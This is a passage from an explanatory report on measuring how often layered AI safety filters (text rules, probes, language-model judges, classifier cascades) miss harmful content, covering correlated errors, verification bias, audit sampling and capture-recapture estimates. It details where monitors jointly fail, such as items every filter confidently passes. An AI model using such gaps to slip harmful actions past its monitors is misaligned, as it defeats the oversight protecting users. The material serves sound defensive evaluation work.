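The task in the study's third dataset is closer to what a filter does. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared the ratings with a human's. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the deviations from the human rating had a correlation of roughly 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, because when the human is wrong, every model that is right deviates in the same direction. Wrong reference labels can make filters look correlated in the same way.

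Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that comes nearer to phi. It takes the agreement between two models, subtracts what their accuracies alone would produce, and divides by the most that could remain. With yes-or-no verdicts on harmful items and equal miss rates, it is the same as phi. Among 130 models, those with higher accuracy made more similar mistakes, even though the comparison was only between models from different developers. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend. (Yang's question was a different one: how much of the correlation at a given time is due to difficulty.)

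These results come from older models answering exam questions, so nobody should use them to estimate a filter's phi. But they make the high correlation between judges from different companies in Yang's test less surprising, and they suggest that replacing judges with more capable ones may reduce each judge's miss rate without making the misses more independent.

### Adding more filters of the same kind

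*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes how the joint miss rate changes as similar checks are added. The cascade is a veto stack in the sense used here, since a wrong answer gets through only if every check accepts it. Han gives each wrong answer its own probability α of fooling a check. With k checks, the joint miss rate is the average of αᵏ over all wrong answers. For two checks, this is Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

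Each check removes mostly the errors that are easy to catch, so the errors left for later checks are increasingly hard to catch. In Han's main example, one check misses 30% of errors and the correlation between checks is 0.3. Five checks then miss 4.9%, about twenty times the 0.24% that multiplying their miss rates gives. Ten checks miss 1.8%, while multiplying gives about six in a million. If some errors get past every check of this kind, adding more checks cannot lower the miss rate below those errors' share of the total.

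Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but Yang's counts allow a rough check. The four judges missed 13.3% of harmful actions on average under the strict count, and their median phi was 0.43. With these values and a beta distribution for α (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), Han's formula gives a joint miss rate of 3.2%, or about 18 of the 560 actions, while Yang counted 19. Multiplying the four miss rates predicts less than one. A single match is weak support for the formula, particularly because phi came from the same actions, but the comparison shows that multiplying miss rates can badly underestimate how often four judges all miss the same action.

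The theory assumes that the checks are interchangeable, which suits repeated calls to one model better than a mixture of rules, probes and judges. The limit is also hard to measure. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per item were barely enough to distinguish errors that always got through from errors that got through 97% of the time, but fifty were enough.

### Probes and text classifiers

Because a probe reads activations instead of text, it might miss different items than a text classifier does. Cunningham and colleagues' study of Anthropic's classifiers provides a test, comparing a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers of different sizes on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get dangerous information out of the model. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, so that none could look better just by flagging more.

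The probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the larger text classifier's scores than the smaller text classifier's scores did. Averaging the larger classifier's scores with the probe's also stopped more attacks than averaging them with the smaller classifier's, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. The probe was trained on the same kind of data as the text classifiers, so the difference probably comes from its input. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the work, calls the two kinds of classifier "complementary".

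In the production system, a probe checks every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier. The final decision then depends on a weighted average of their scores, with slightly more weight on the probe. In a plain cascade, the second layer alone decides. Here, a strong signal from the probe can still lead to a refusal when the text classifier gives a borderline score. But as in any cascade, an exchange that the probe doesn't escalate gets no second check.

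The comparison supports pairing a probe with a text classifier, but it doesn't give the pair's joint miss rate. A rank correlation covers the whole range of scores, while a miss depends only on whether a harmful item scores below the threshold. Two classifiers can rank most exchanges differently and still both give low scores to the same few harmful ones. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the averaging weights using the same exchanges they tested on, which somewhat inflates the combinations' measured performance. Equal weights did nearly as well, though, for the probe and the larger text classifier.

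## What is lost when each layer sees only part of the traffic?

To calculate the correlation between two filters' misses, a developer needs items that both filters have judged. Production systems often have few such items because they run their filters in series, as the cascades at Anthropic and OpenAI do. Running every layer on every item (parallel testing) would stop the same items, but the developer could learn much more from the logs.

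### Which verdicts are missing

The table shows which combinations of verdicts the logs contain when filter A runs before filter B.

| A's verdict | B's verdict | Veto stack in series | Escalation cascade in series | Either in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | Missing | Recorded | Recorded |
| Flags | Passes | Missing | Recorded | Recorded |
| Passes | Flags | Recorded | Missing | Recorded |
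| Passes | Passes | Recorded | Missing | Recorded |

In a veto stack, B never runs on the items A stopped, and in a cascade it never runs on the items A let through. Either way, the developer knows the total number of items in the two missing cells but not the number in each. In some cascades, B skips some items of both kinds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. The second classifier, which needs more compute, runs only on items that score between the thresholds, so it never checks the probe's most confident flags or passes.

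A developer can still estimate the end-to-end miss rate from serial logs if they have true labels for a random sample of traffic. The miss rate depends on how often both layers pass harmful traffic in a veto stack, or how often both flag it in a cascade, and the logs record these cases. But without B's missing verdicts, the developer can't work out how B would perform alone, how strongly its errors correlate with A's, or what would happen if the layers were rearranged.

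### One thousand harmful items

Suppose that 1,000 harmful items reach a veto stack, and that both filters score all of them.

| | B flags | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| A misses | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Each filter alone misses 20% of the 1,000 items, so multiplying their miss rates predicts a combined miss rate of 4%, or 40 items. The stack misses 140 items, or 14%. B alone catches 800 items, but A has already caught 740 of them, so B stops only 60 of the 200 that A lets through.

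Multiplication does give the right answer if B's miss rate is the one for A's leftovers, the harmful items that A missed:

J = (A's miss rate) × (B's miss rate on what A missed) = 200/1,000 × 140/200 = 14%

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact whether or not the errors are correlated, because the 200 items that A missed appear in both fractions and cancel. B's solo miss rate of 20% averages its 7.5% rate on the items that A caught and its 70% rate on those A missed, and only the 70% affects the stack's miss rate. The solo rate can replace the 70% only if the two filters' errors are independent. A third layer adds another factor, its miss rate on the items that both A and B missed.

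The catch rate of a cascade is instead A's catch rate times B's catch rate on the items A caught. A catches 80% of the harmful items and B catches 92.5% of those (740 of 800), so the cascade stops 74% and misses 26%. Multiplying the solo catch rates would have given a catch rate of 64% and a miss rate of 36%.

Filter B therefore has a sensitivity of 80% alone, 30% behind A in a veto stack and 92.5% behind A in a cascade. Someone who read only the veto stack's logs might well decide to replace B. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, warn against this kind of comparison in cancer screening. In their example, which approximates mammography followed by MRI, mammography misses 31% of cancers, MRI alone misses 14%, and both miss the same 9%. MRI would find 86% of all cancers but only 71% of those that mammography missed.

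Serial data aren't enough to convert one of these figures into another. If the veto stack in the example ran in series, B's solo miss rate could be from 14% to 94%, depending on how many of A's 800 catches B would have missed. In a cascade the range would be 6% to 26%.

B's miss rate on the items A misses also changes whenever A does. Suppose an update lets A catch 30 of the 60 items that only B used to catch. B's miss rate on A's leftovers rises from 70% (140 of 200) to 82% (140 of 170), although B hasn't changed and the stack still misses 140 items. The extra cloud rules in Yang's study had a similar effect on phi.

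### Verification bias

The example assumes that somebody knows which items are harmful. In practice, reviewers mostly label what a filter has flagged, so a sensitivity calculated from their labels is too high. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, because doctors are more likely to verify a positive test than a negative one. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

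*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives a numerical example that applies directly to a filter. Of 1,000 items, 100 are harmful. The filter has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Reviewers label every item it flags but only a tenth of those it passes.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, all items | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless, all items | 90 | 810 |
| Harmful, labelled items | 80 | 2 |
| Harmless, labelled items | 90 | 81 |

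Among the labelled items, the filter caught 80 of 82 harmful ones, so its miss rate appears to be 2% when it is actually 20%. Its specificity appears to be 47% when it is actually 90%, because most of the harmless items that the filter correctly passed have no label.

The bias can be strong enough to hide the effect of serial testing. In the example from Ringham and colleagues, only a tenth of participants have a procedure that would reveal a cancer both tests missed. The investigators would count the other participants with such cancers as healthy, so MRI would appear to find 96% of the cancers that mammography missed, when it actually finds 71%.

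### The Begg and Greenes correction

Labelling only some of the items distorts sensitivity, but it leaves two other figures intact. In Alonzo's example, 47% of flagged items and 2.4% of passed items are harmful, both in the full data and among the labelled items. Begg and Greenes (1983) use these shares to reconstruct the full table. Let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of flagged and passed items, and let p₁ and p₀ be the harmful shares of the labelled items in each group. Then

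sensitivity = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)

Here n₁p₁ = 170 × 80/170 = 80 and n₀p₀ = 830 × 2/83 = 20, which gives the correct sensitivity of 80%. In effect, each labelled item that the filter passed counts ten times because it represents ten passed items.

For a layered filter, the same calculation can be done separately for each combination of verdicts. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) does this for three prostate cancer tests, which have eight possible combinations of results. Separating the combinations matters if reviewers read some at higher rates than others, for example a larger share of the items that a cascade's second layer cleared than of those its first layer passed.

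The correction can be large. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, apply it to data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, only 471 of whom went on to have the definitive test. It lowers the scan's estimated sensitivity from 97.5% to 81.9%. Alonzo reports a drop from 74.1% to 24.0% for a stress test in another heart study.

The method assumes that, among items with the same recorded verdicts, the labelled ones are as likely to be harmful as the rest. Random sampling within each combination of verdicts guarantees this. Labels from user reports or investigators' hunches can violate the assumption, because people report and investigate what already looks suspicious. If such items make up most of the labelled passes, p₀ is too high and the corrected sensitivity is too low.

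Arifin and Yusof estimated the scan's sensitivity at 71% instead of 82% when they used a model that also lets referral depend on whether the patient was really ill. Choosing between the two estimates requires knowing how doctors picked patients for the definitive test, which can't be worked out from the table of results. Without any assumption about referral, the data give only a range of possible sensitivities. In the stress-test study, 409 of 487 patients had no definitive result, and trying every possible number of ill patients among them gives a sensitivity anywhere from 10% to 83%.

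If reviewers label no passed items, the correction fails because the share p₀ becomes zero divided by zero. Setting p₀ to zero would give any filter that catches anything a sensitivity of 100%. Day and colleagues' data come close to this case. Of 221 men who were negative on all three tests, one had a biopsy, because a computer system had spotted a lesion on his scan. The formula would assign his result to the other 220. Day and colleagues recommend verifying a random share of people with negative results.

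A few labels on passed items make the formula usable, but a single label can still change the estimate substantially. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 patients are scanned, 400 have normal results, and 40 of those 400 have a biopsy. The corrected sensitivity is 100% if the biopsies find no cancers, 87% if they find one, and 77% if they find two. The number of labels needed for a stable estimate depends heavily on prevalence.

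### What flagged items alone can show

Some comparisons don't require labels on passed items. Suppose the two filters in the 1,000-item example run in parallel and reviewers label everything that either one flags. They find 860 harmful items, of which A caught 800 and B caught 800. Without the total number of harmful items, they can't calculate either filter's sensitivity. They can still calculate the ratio of the two, called the relative sensitivity, because the total cancels out. Here it is 800/800, or 1. The stack's sensitivity relative to A alone is 860/800, so adding B increases the number of catches by 7.5%.

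These ratios would be the same if 4,140 items had escaped both filters instead of 140, and the stack would then miss 83%. Developers can use relative sensitivity to choose between filters, but not to determine whether either is good enough. *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests* (Böhning and Patilea, 2008) uses the overlap between what two tests catch to estimate how many cases both miss, but this requires further assumptions.

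Flagged items also show how many extra false alarms come with the extra catches. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* uses the ratio of extra false positives to extra true positives. If B flags 300 harmless items that A passes and makes 60 extra catches, the ratio is five extra false alarms per extra catch. This ratio depends on prevalence, so it may not hold for other traffic.

Serial logs allow fewer comparisons. A veto stack's logs still show that B adds 60 catches to A's 800, but they don't give the relative sensitivity of A and B, because B never judged A's catches. A cascade's logs show how many of A's catches B confirms, but not what B would have caught among the items A passed.

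Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, solve this problem for medical trials in which only people who are positive on one test take the other. The organisers choose at random which test each person takes first. The share of cases that both tests catch is A's sensitivity times the share of A's catches that B confirms. It is also B's sensitivity times the share of B's catches that A confirms. Setting the two products equal gives

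(A's sensitivity) / (B's sensitivity) = (share of B's catches that A confirms) / (share of A's catches that B confirms)

If B caught 770 items on its own instead of 800, still including 740 of A's, the ratio would be 96.1% (740/770) to 92.5% (740/800), or 1.04, which matches 800/770. For filters, the expensive layer would need to run first on only a small random share of traffic. The method requires that a filter's verdict not depend on whether it runs first.

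### Silent scoring and random routing

The most complete remedy for missing verdicts is to run every layer on every item but act only on the usual verdict. Engineers call this shadow mode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes it from A/B testing, in which the new system serves some users. Measuring the layers in shadow mode doesn't reduce any user's protection.

Cunningham and colleagues ran their production system in shadow on live traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, and found that it would have refused 0.05% of queries. This is a flag rate, not a miss rate. Running the whole cascade in shadow does not fill the gap in the table, because the text classifier still gives a verdict only on exchanges that the probe escalates.

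Only 5.5% of traffic reaches the text classifier, so running it on everything to fill the gap would multiply its workload by about 18. Delay is less of a problem, since silent scoring can happen after the user has the answer. OpenAI already runs a separate monitor on all of Astra's tool-using work to check whether the model is exceeding its instructions, though the company says this takes significant computing power.

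Random routing takes much less computation. The developer sends a small random share of traffic to every layer, whatever the earlier layers decided, and records all the verdicts. Sending the text classifier a random 1% of the exchanges that the probe doesn't escalate would add only about 17% to its workload. Each of those exchanges then counts 100 times in the estimates. In a veto stack, the routed items have to include some that A stopped. If A blocks prompts and B reads responses, B can judge a blocked prompt's response only if the developer lets the model write one and withholds it from the user.

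Both remedies supply missing verdicts without establishing whether an item is actually harmful. Glueck, Lamb and colleagues (2009), in *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests*, found that even trials in which everyone takes both tests give biased results if only people with suspicious scores get the definitive test. Reviewers therefore also have to label a random sample of the routed items, including some that every layer passed.

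## How many labels does a direct audit need?

A direct audit compares the number of harmful items that the whole layered filter stopped with the number it let through. Reviewers look only at the system's final decisions, so they don't need to assume anything about how the layers' errors are correlated. However, the audit can require many labels, because harmless items may outnumber the misses by tens of thousands to one.

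Suppose a system handles 10,000,000 exchanges in a month and blocks 5,000 of them. Reviewers read all the blocked exchanges and find that 4,000 were harmful. If M harmful exchanges got through, the system's sensitivity is 4,000/(4,000 + M), so the audit has to estimate M.

### Reading a random sample

The simplest audit sample is a random draw from the 9,995,000 passed exchanges. Suppose reviewers label 3,000 of them and every one is harmless. A sample of this size can easily contain no harmful exchanges even if thousands got through, so the resulting estimates of zero for M and 100% for sensitivity are unreliable. If a share p of passed exchanges is harmful, n random ones are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This gives the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the share of cases at 3/n when a sample of n contains none. Drug-safety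 specialists use the rule for side effects that no trial participant had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

Here the limit is 0.1% of passed exchanges, or about 10,000 misses, so sensitivity could be as low as 29%. The table shows how slowly the limit improves with more labels if every label is "harmless".

| Labels, all harmless | Upper limit on misses | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
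|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 9,995 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 2,999 | 57% |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 67,500 | 444 | 90% |
| 142,500 | 210 | 95% |

Showing that sensitivity is at least 90% takes about 67,500 labels. At two minutes per label, one reviewer would need more than a year of full-time work. A good system would still often fail the audit. If the true sensitivity is 95%, about 210 harmful exchanges got through, and a random sample of 67,500 has a 24% chance of containing none of them. The chance rises to 76% if the true sensitivity is 99%.

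If one of the 3,000 exchanges in the first sample had been harmful, the estimate would have been 3,332 misses and a sensitivity of 55% instead of 100%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied the same problem in searches of legal documents, where lawyers must show they found most of the relevant ones. He warned that quoting the estimate without a confidence interval rewards small samples, because a searcher who checks fewer of the rejected documents is less likely to find a relevant one.

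The usual interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, is not much better when there are so few finds. In Webber's simulations of legal searches, such 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time. He recommends estimating a probability distribution for the number of relevant documents in each group (retrieved and rejected), then drawing repeatedly from both to find the plausible values of recall. Intervals from this method contained the true recall 95% of the time.

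Webber also found that putting about 20% of the labels on retrieved documents and 80% on the rest gave nearly the narrowest interval in most of his scenarios. Labels on blocked exchanges matter even less in the example. Labeling a random 500 of the 5,000 blocked exchanges would have put the number of harmful ones at 4,000, give or take about 175, which is negligible compared with the uncertainty about M.

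A developer could instead collect harmful exchanges and count how many the system blocked. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 confirmed positives are enough to estimate a sensitivity near 85% to within about 8.5 percentage points, which is good enough for many purposes. But the 100 have to be representative. If 400 harmful exchanges got through in the example, the month's traffic contained 4,400 in total, and the developer would have to label about 227,000 randomly chosen exchanges to find 100 of them.

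### Sampling by filter score

Most filters produce a score, and exchanges that scored just below the blocking threshold are more likely to be harmful than the rest. Stratified sampling takes advantage of this by dividing the passed exchanges into groups (strata) and sampling each at its own rate. If group s has N_s exchanges, and reviewers find r_s harmful ones among n_s random labels, then

M̂ = Σ N_s r_s/n_s

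with a variance of approximately Σ N_s² p_s(1 − p_s)/n_s, where p_s is the harmful share of the group. Suppose reviewers use most of their 3,000 labels on the 100,000 highest-scoring passed exchanges.

| Passed exchanges | Number | Labels | Harmful found | Estimated misses | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 100,000 | 2,000 | 6 | 300 | about 590 |
| All others | 9,895,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | about 29,700 |

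Unlike the random sample, the audit found real misses, and it gives a rough count of those near the threshold. The estimated sensitivity is 93%. But the 1,000 labels in the larger group are still consistent with nearly 30,000 misses there, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 12%. The random sample of the same size gave a lower limit of 29%.

Neyman allocation divides labels between groups by making n_s proportional to N_s√(p_s(1 − p_s)). Suppose the larger group contains only 99 harmful exchanges, or one in 100,000. The formula would still put 85% of the labels there, because each harmful exchange found would represent so many exchanges. With 3,000 labels divided this way, the standard error of M̂ would be about 670, compared with 1,150 for a plain random sample. A random sample would need about three times as many labels to match that, but the error is still larger than the 399 misses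 the audit is trying to count. An auditor also can't apply the formula exactly, because it requires the harmful shares that the audit is supposed to find.

For a layered filter, the verdicts themselves can define the groups. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues) describes a competition in which eleven teams searched 569,034 messages from the energy company Enron for documents relevant to a mock lawsuit. The organisers grouped the documents by which teams had submitted them, so a search with five teams had 32 groups, including one for documents that no team had submitted. This last group corresponds to the exchanges that every layer of a veto stack passed, and most of the uncertainty came from it. In one search, a team's estimated recall was 78%. The standard interval for that estimate had an upper limit of 107%, while Webber's method gives a range of 45%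 to 93%. This range is wide largely because samples from the unsubmitted group contained few or no relevant documents.

### Giving every item its own chance

Importance sampling does without groups and gives each passed item its own chance of selection, usually higher for higher scores. Reviewers make m independent draws, and each draw selects item j with probability p_j. The estimate is

M̂ = (1/m) Σ yᵢ/pᵢ

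where yᵢ is 1 if the i-th draw is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Dividing by the probability corrects for the fact that high-scoring items turn up too often. On average M̂ equals M even if the scores are poor, as long as every harmful item has some chance of selection. The variance is

Var(M̂) = (1/m)(Σ 1/p_j − M²)

where the sum runs over all the harmful items that got through. If the scores picked out those items perfectly, each would have p_j = 1/M and the variance would be zero. A harmful item with a very low score has the opposite effect because its 1/p_j is huge. With 3,000 draws in the example, an exchange with a tenth of the average chance of selection would add about 33,000 misses to the estimate if it came up. It almost never would, and an auditor who calculates the standard error from the draws would then see no sign that anything was missing.

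*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. It samples each item with a probability proportional to its views times its risk score, plus a small constant that keeps low-scoring items from dropping out. For three policies, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

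In simulations by Dobi and colleagues with violations at 0.5%, weighting the sample by score as well as by views made the confidence interval 46% narrower than weighting by views alone. Weighting by the fourth power of the score raised violations to a fifth of the sample, but it made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items dominated each estimate. Making the scores less informative, to mimic an outdated model, widened the interval by up to 63% but left the estimate almost unbiased.

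Pinterest measures violating content as a share of what users saw. To calculate a miss rate from that share, a developer would also need to know how much violating content the filters had stopped. A language model produces the labels, which is how Pinterest can afford between 10,000 and 100,000 of them a day for each policy.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines the two designs. It gives each group a share of the labels equal to its share of the items, then draws items by score within the group. On a proprietary dataset where the classifier was wrong about 0.44% of items, 500 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 3,160 random ones. The same number of labels matched about 2,090 random ones with importance sampling alone and about 1,285 with stratified sampling alone. The combination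 is most useful when the scores are misleading. On a small breast cancer dataset, importance sampling did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combination did 1.65 times as well as random sampling.

Adding fixed group shares to importance sampling does not always help. With 2,500 labels on the proprietary dataset, importance sampling alone performed slightly better. Fixing each group's share of the labels removes some random variation, but it also prevents the sampler from taking extra labels from groups with many errors. Adaptive methods, which update the selection chances as labels arrive, did better still on a set of handwritten digits. These results are encouraging but probably overstate what a safety team would gain, because an error rate of 0.44% is about 110 times the harmful share of passed traffic if 400 harmful exchanges got through, and the errors include false alarms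 as well as misses.

### Items that every filter confidently passes

Score-guided sampling works worst on harmful items that every filter scores low, and correlated errors produce these items. An auditor can look for them using signals that don't depend on the filters' scores, such as user reports, investigators' leads or a different kind of detector (like Yang's text rules alongside language-model judges).

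Items flagged by a new source can be sampled as a separate group. Suppose a set of text rules flags 50,000 of the 9,895,000 low-scoring exchanges, and labeling a random 1,000 of them turns up five harmful ones. That adds an estimated 250 misses, which no practical amount of random reading would have found. But it barely lowers the upper limit on misses, because only random labels from the other 9,845,000 exchanges can show that those contain few.

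The auditor also has to know each item's chance of selection. If investigators following up leads find 40 harmful exchanges, M is at least 40, but the auditor can't tell whether that is 40 out of 50 or 40 out of 5,000. Adding the 40 to the 3,000 random labels as if they were also drawn at random would put the number of misses at about 131,000, an extreme case of verification bias. The safe way to use the 40 is to treat them as a fully labelled group, which adds exactly 40 to the estimate.

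User reports can't replace a random sample either. Dobi and colleagues found that their estimates were only weakly correlated with confirmed reports.

### Prediction-powered inference

A language model can read far more traffic than human reviewers can, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct the model's average over a much larger set of items. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula, which for yes-or-no verdicts becomes

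harmful share = λ × (average verdict on the unlabelled items) + average of (label − λ × verdict) on the labelled items

If the labelled items are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however biased the model is. With λ = 0 the formula does not use the model, and with λ = 1 it is the original version of the method. A refinement called PPI++ sets λ to minimize the variance.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the variance of each version. Suppose harm is rare, with 400 harmful exchanges getting through, and a judge reads all the passed traffic. It flags 80% of the harmful exchanges and 0.1% of the harmless ones, which would be excellent for most purposes. That amounts to 320 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones. With λ = 1, the variance is about 25 times what it would be with no judge,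 because every false alarm in the labelled sample adds noise. With the best λ, the judge lowers the variance by 2.5%, so reviewers would need only 39 labels for every 40 they needed without it.

When harm is this rare, the saving is roughly the judge's sensitivity times its precision (the share of its flags that are correct). Here that is 0.8 × 0.031, or about 2.5%. If the judge had a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, about 320 of its 420 flags would be correct and the saving would be 61%.

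Results from tasks with common outcomes therefore don't apply to rare ones. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method whose intervals remain valid even if the auditor checks the result after every label and stops when satisfied. The method needed 616 human labels to estimate the share of misinformation in a set of headlines, while the best competing method needed 742. But 55% of the headlines were misinformation, and the target was an interval ten percentage points wide, which is far too wide to measure a harmful share of one in 25,000.

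A judge with many false alarms is more useful for choosing which exchanges reviewers read. If reviewers labelled a random 1,000 of the 10,315 exchanges the judge flagged, they would find about 31 harmful ones and could estimate the total in that group, 320, to within about 110. The 80 harmful exchanges that the judge also missed would be among the nearly ten million it did not flag, and the rule of three would apply to that group as before.

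### When the labels are wrong

All these figures assume that the reference labels, the judgements the audit treats as true, are correct. A reviewer who wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless exchanges as harmful would add about 10,000 false misses to the estimate for the 9,995,000 passed exchanges. The system would then appear to have a sensitivity of about 29% even if it had let nothing harmful through. Overlooking harmful exchanges does much less damage, since a reviewer who overlooks 10% of them lowers the count of misses by only 10%. For this reason, Pinterest tunes its labelling prompts mainly to avoid false positives.

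An error rate of 0.1% would be low for a difficult judgement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that mental health clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a model's response was desirable. Those responses came from serious mental health situations, so reviewers should disagree far less often on ordinary traffic. But borderline exchanges are common enough that a few reviewers who read the policy strictly could produce more false misses than there are real ones.

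The standard correction comes from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening. Let a be the share of items that the labeller marks as harmful, f the share of harmless items it wrongly marks, and r the share of harmful items it correctly marks. Then a = rθ + f(1 − θ), where θ is the true harmful share, and solving for θ gives

θ = (a − f)/(r − f)

Suppose again that 400 harmful exchanges got through, with f at 0.1% and r at 90%. A labeller that read all the passed traffic would mark 360 harmful exchanges and 9,995 harmless ones as harmful, and the formula would correctly return 400. But a and f are almost equal, so a small error in f causes a large error in the estimate. If the auditor took f to be 0.09%, the formula would return about 1,500 misses, and at 0.11% it would return a negative number.

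Analysts usually replace a negative corrected estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when it corrects GPT-5.4's judgements of whether two comments from reviews of a scientific paper are similar. The model wrongly marked 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%) as similar, so the corrected share of similar pairs is zero whenever the model marks fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. A safety audit that followed the same rule could report no misses because its labeller makes too many mistakes to detect them.

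An auditor would need trustworthy labels on about 384,000 harmless items to estimate an f of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value with 95% confidence. That is several times more than the direct audit itself needs. Dobi and colleagues likewise find that f is the main source of uncertainty when violations are rare. They publish the uncorrected figure and apply the correction only when f reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or when the labeller's bias could be mistaken for a real change.

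Another option is to apply the correction only where harm is common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looks for documented pregnancies in police reports of road crashes, where the prevalence is about one in a thousand. It corrects for labelling errors only within a group of reports where the apparent prevalence is about a thousand times higher. The correction is stable there, but it covers only cases in that group. For a filter audit, the equivalent group would be the high-scoring exchanges, so the correction would again leave out the confident passes.

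Rechecking the positives is usually easier. At an error rate of 0.1%, a sample of 67,500 passed exchanges would produce about 68 false positives, and a panel of experts could reread them all in a day or two. The TREC organisers did something similar by letting teams appeal against assessments to a senior lawyer, whose decision was final. Rereading removes most of the false misses without an estimate of f, but it can't recover harmful exchanges that the first reviewer marked harmless.

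Those overlooked exchanges are a bigger problem than the 10% in the example suggests, particularly if the labeller is a language model. A labeller with an r of 90% on typical harmful exchanges may have a much lower r on the ones that got past the filters, just as filter B did much worse on the items that A had missed. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports an extreme case from an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. By the rule of three, the gate would catch at most 13% of such defects. The judge that scored the conversations had detected many problems of this kind, but its scores had no effect on the gate. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't help here, because it adjusts the share of items that the labeller marks, and a labeller like this marks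 none.

Dobi and colleagues estimate r and f from human checks on a random part of the same daily sample, so the rates describe the traffic they measure. In a filter audit, this works well for f because harmless exchanges are plentiful. But to measure r, reviewers would need many confirmed harmful exchanges that had got past every filter. If 400 had got through, they would find about three by labelling 67,500 exchanges at random.

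## How can miss rates be estimated from the filters' agreement alone?

A direct audit is expensive because people have to find the few harmful items that every filter passed. The filters' verdicts cost far less, and they give some information about the filters' accuracy. If two filters with unrelated errors catch nearly the same harmful items, each is probably catching most of them. If they catch mostly different ones, both have probably missed many others. Statisticians have used this idea to estimate the miss rate without labels on passed items, but the basic methods all assume conditional independence, among harmless items as well as harmful ones.

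### Capture–recapture

The simplest method comes from counting animals. A biologist marks 100 fish and puts them back, then catches another 100 and finds marks on 20 of them. The marked fish seem to make up a fifth of the lake's population, so the lake holds about 500. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) traces the formula to Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930:

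estimated total = n₁n₂/n₁₂

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and n₁₂ is the number of animals in both. According to *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025), the mathematician George Pólya suggested the same formula for estimating the number of errors in a text checked by two proofreaders. In 1978 Goldberg and Wittes used capture–recapture to estimate how many breast cancers a screening programme had missed, and long-term follow-up of everyone screened supported the method.

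Suppose filters A and B, from the earlier example with 1,000 harmful items, run in parallel, and reviewers label everything that either one flags. Each filter catches 800 harmful items, and both catch 740 of the same items. The formula gives a total of 800 × 800/740, or about 865. The reviewers have already found 860, so only about 5 seem to have escaped both filters, when 140 actually did.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) lists the assumptions behind the formula. The population stays the same between catches, nobody mistakes one member for another, all members are equally easy to catch, and the two catches are independent. Independence fails here because B catches 92.5% of the items that A caught but only 30% of those that A missed. The formula applies the 92.5% rate to all harmful items. If the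 errors had been independent, the filters would have shared 640 catches and the formula would have returned exactly 1,000. The assumption that all items are equally easy to catch is also likely to fail in practice, since in Eckhardt and Lee's model misses overlap because some items are hard for every filter.

The margin of error does not reflect the problem. The usual variance formula gives a 95% interval of 860 to 870 for the total. More traffic would narrow the interval relative to the total, but the interval would still be centered on the wrong value.

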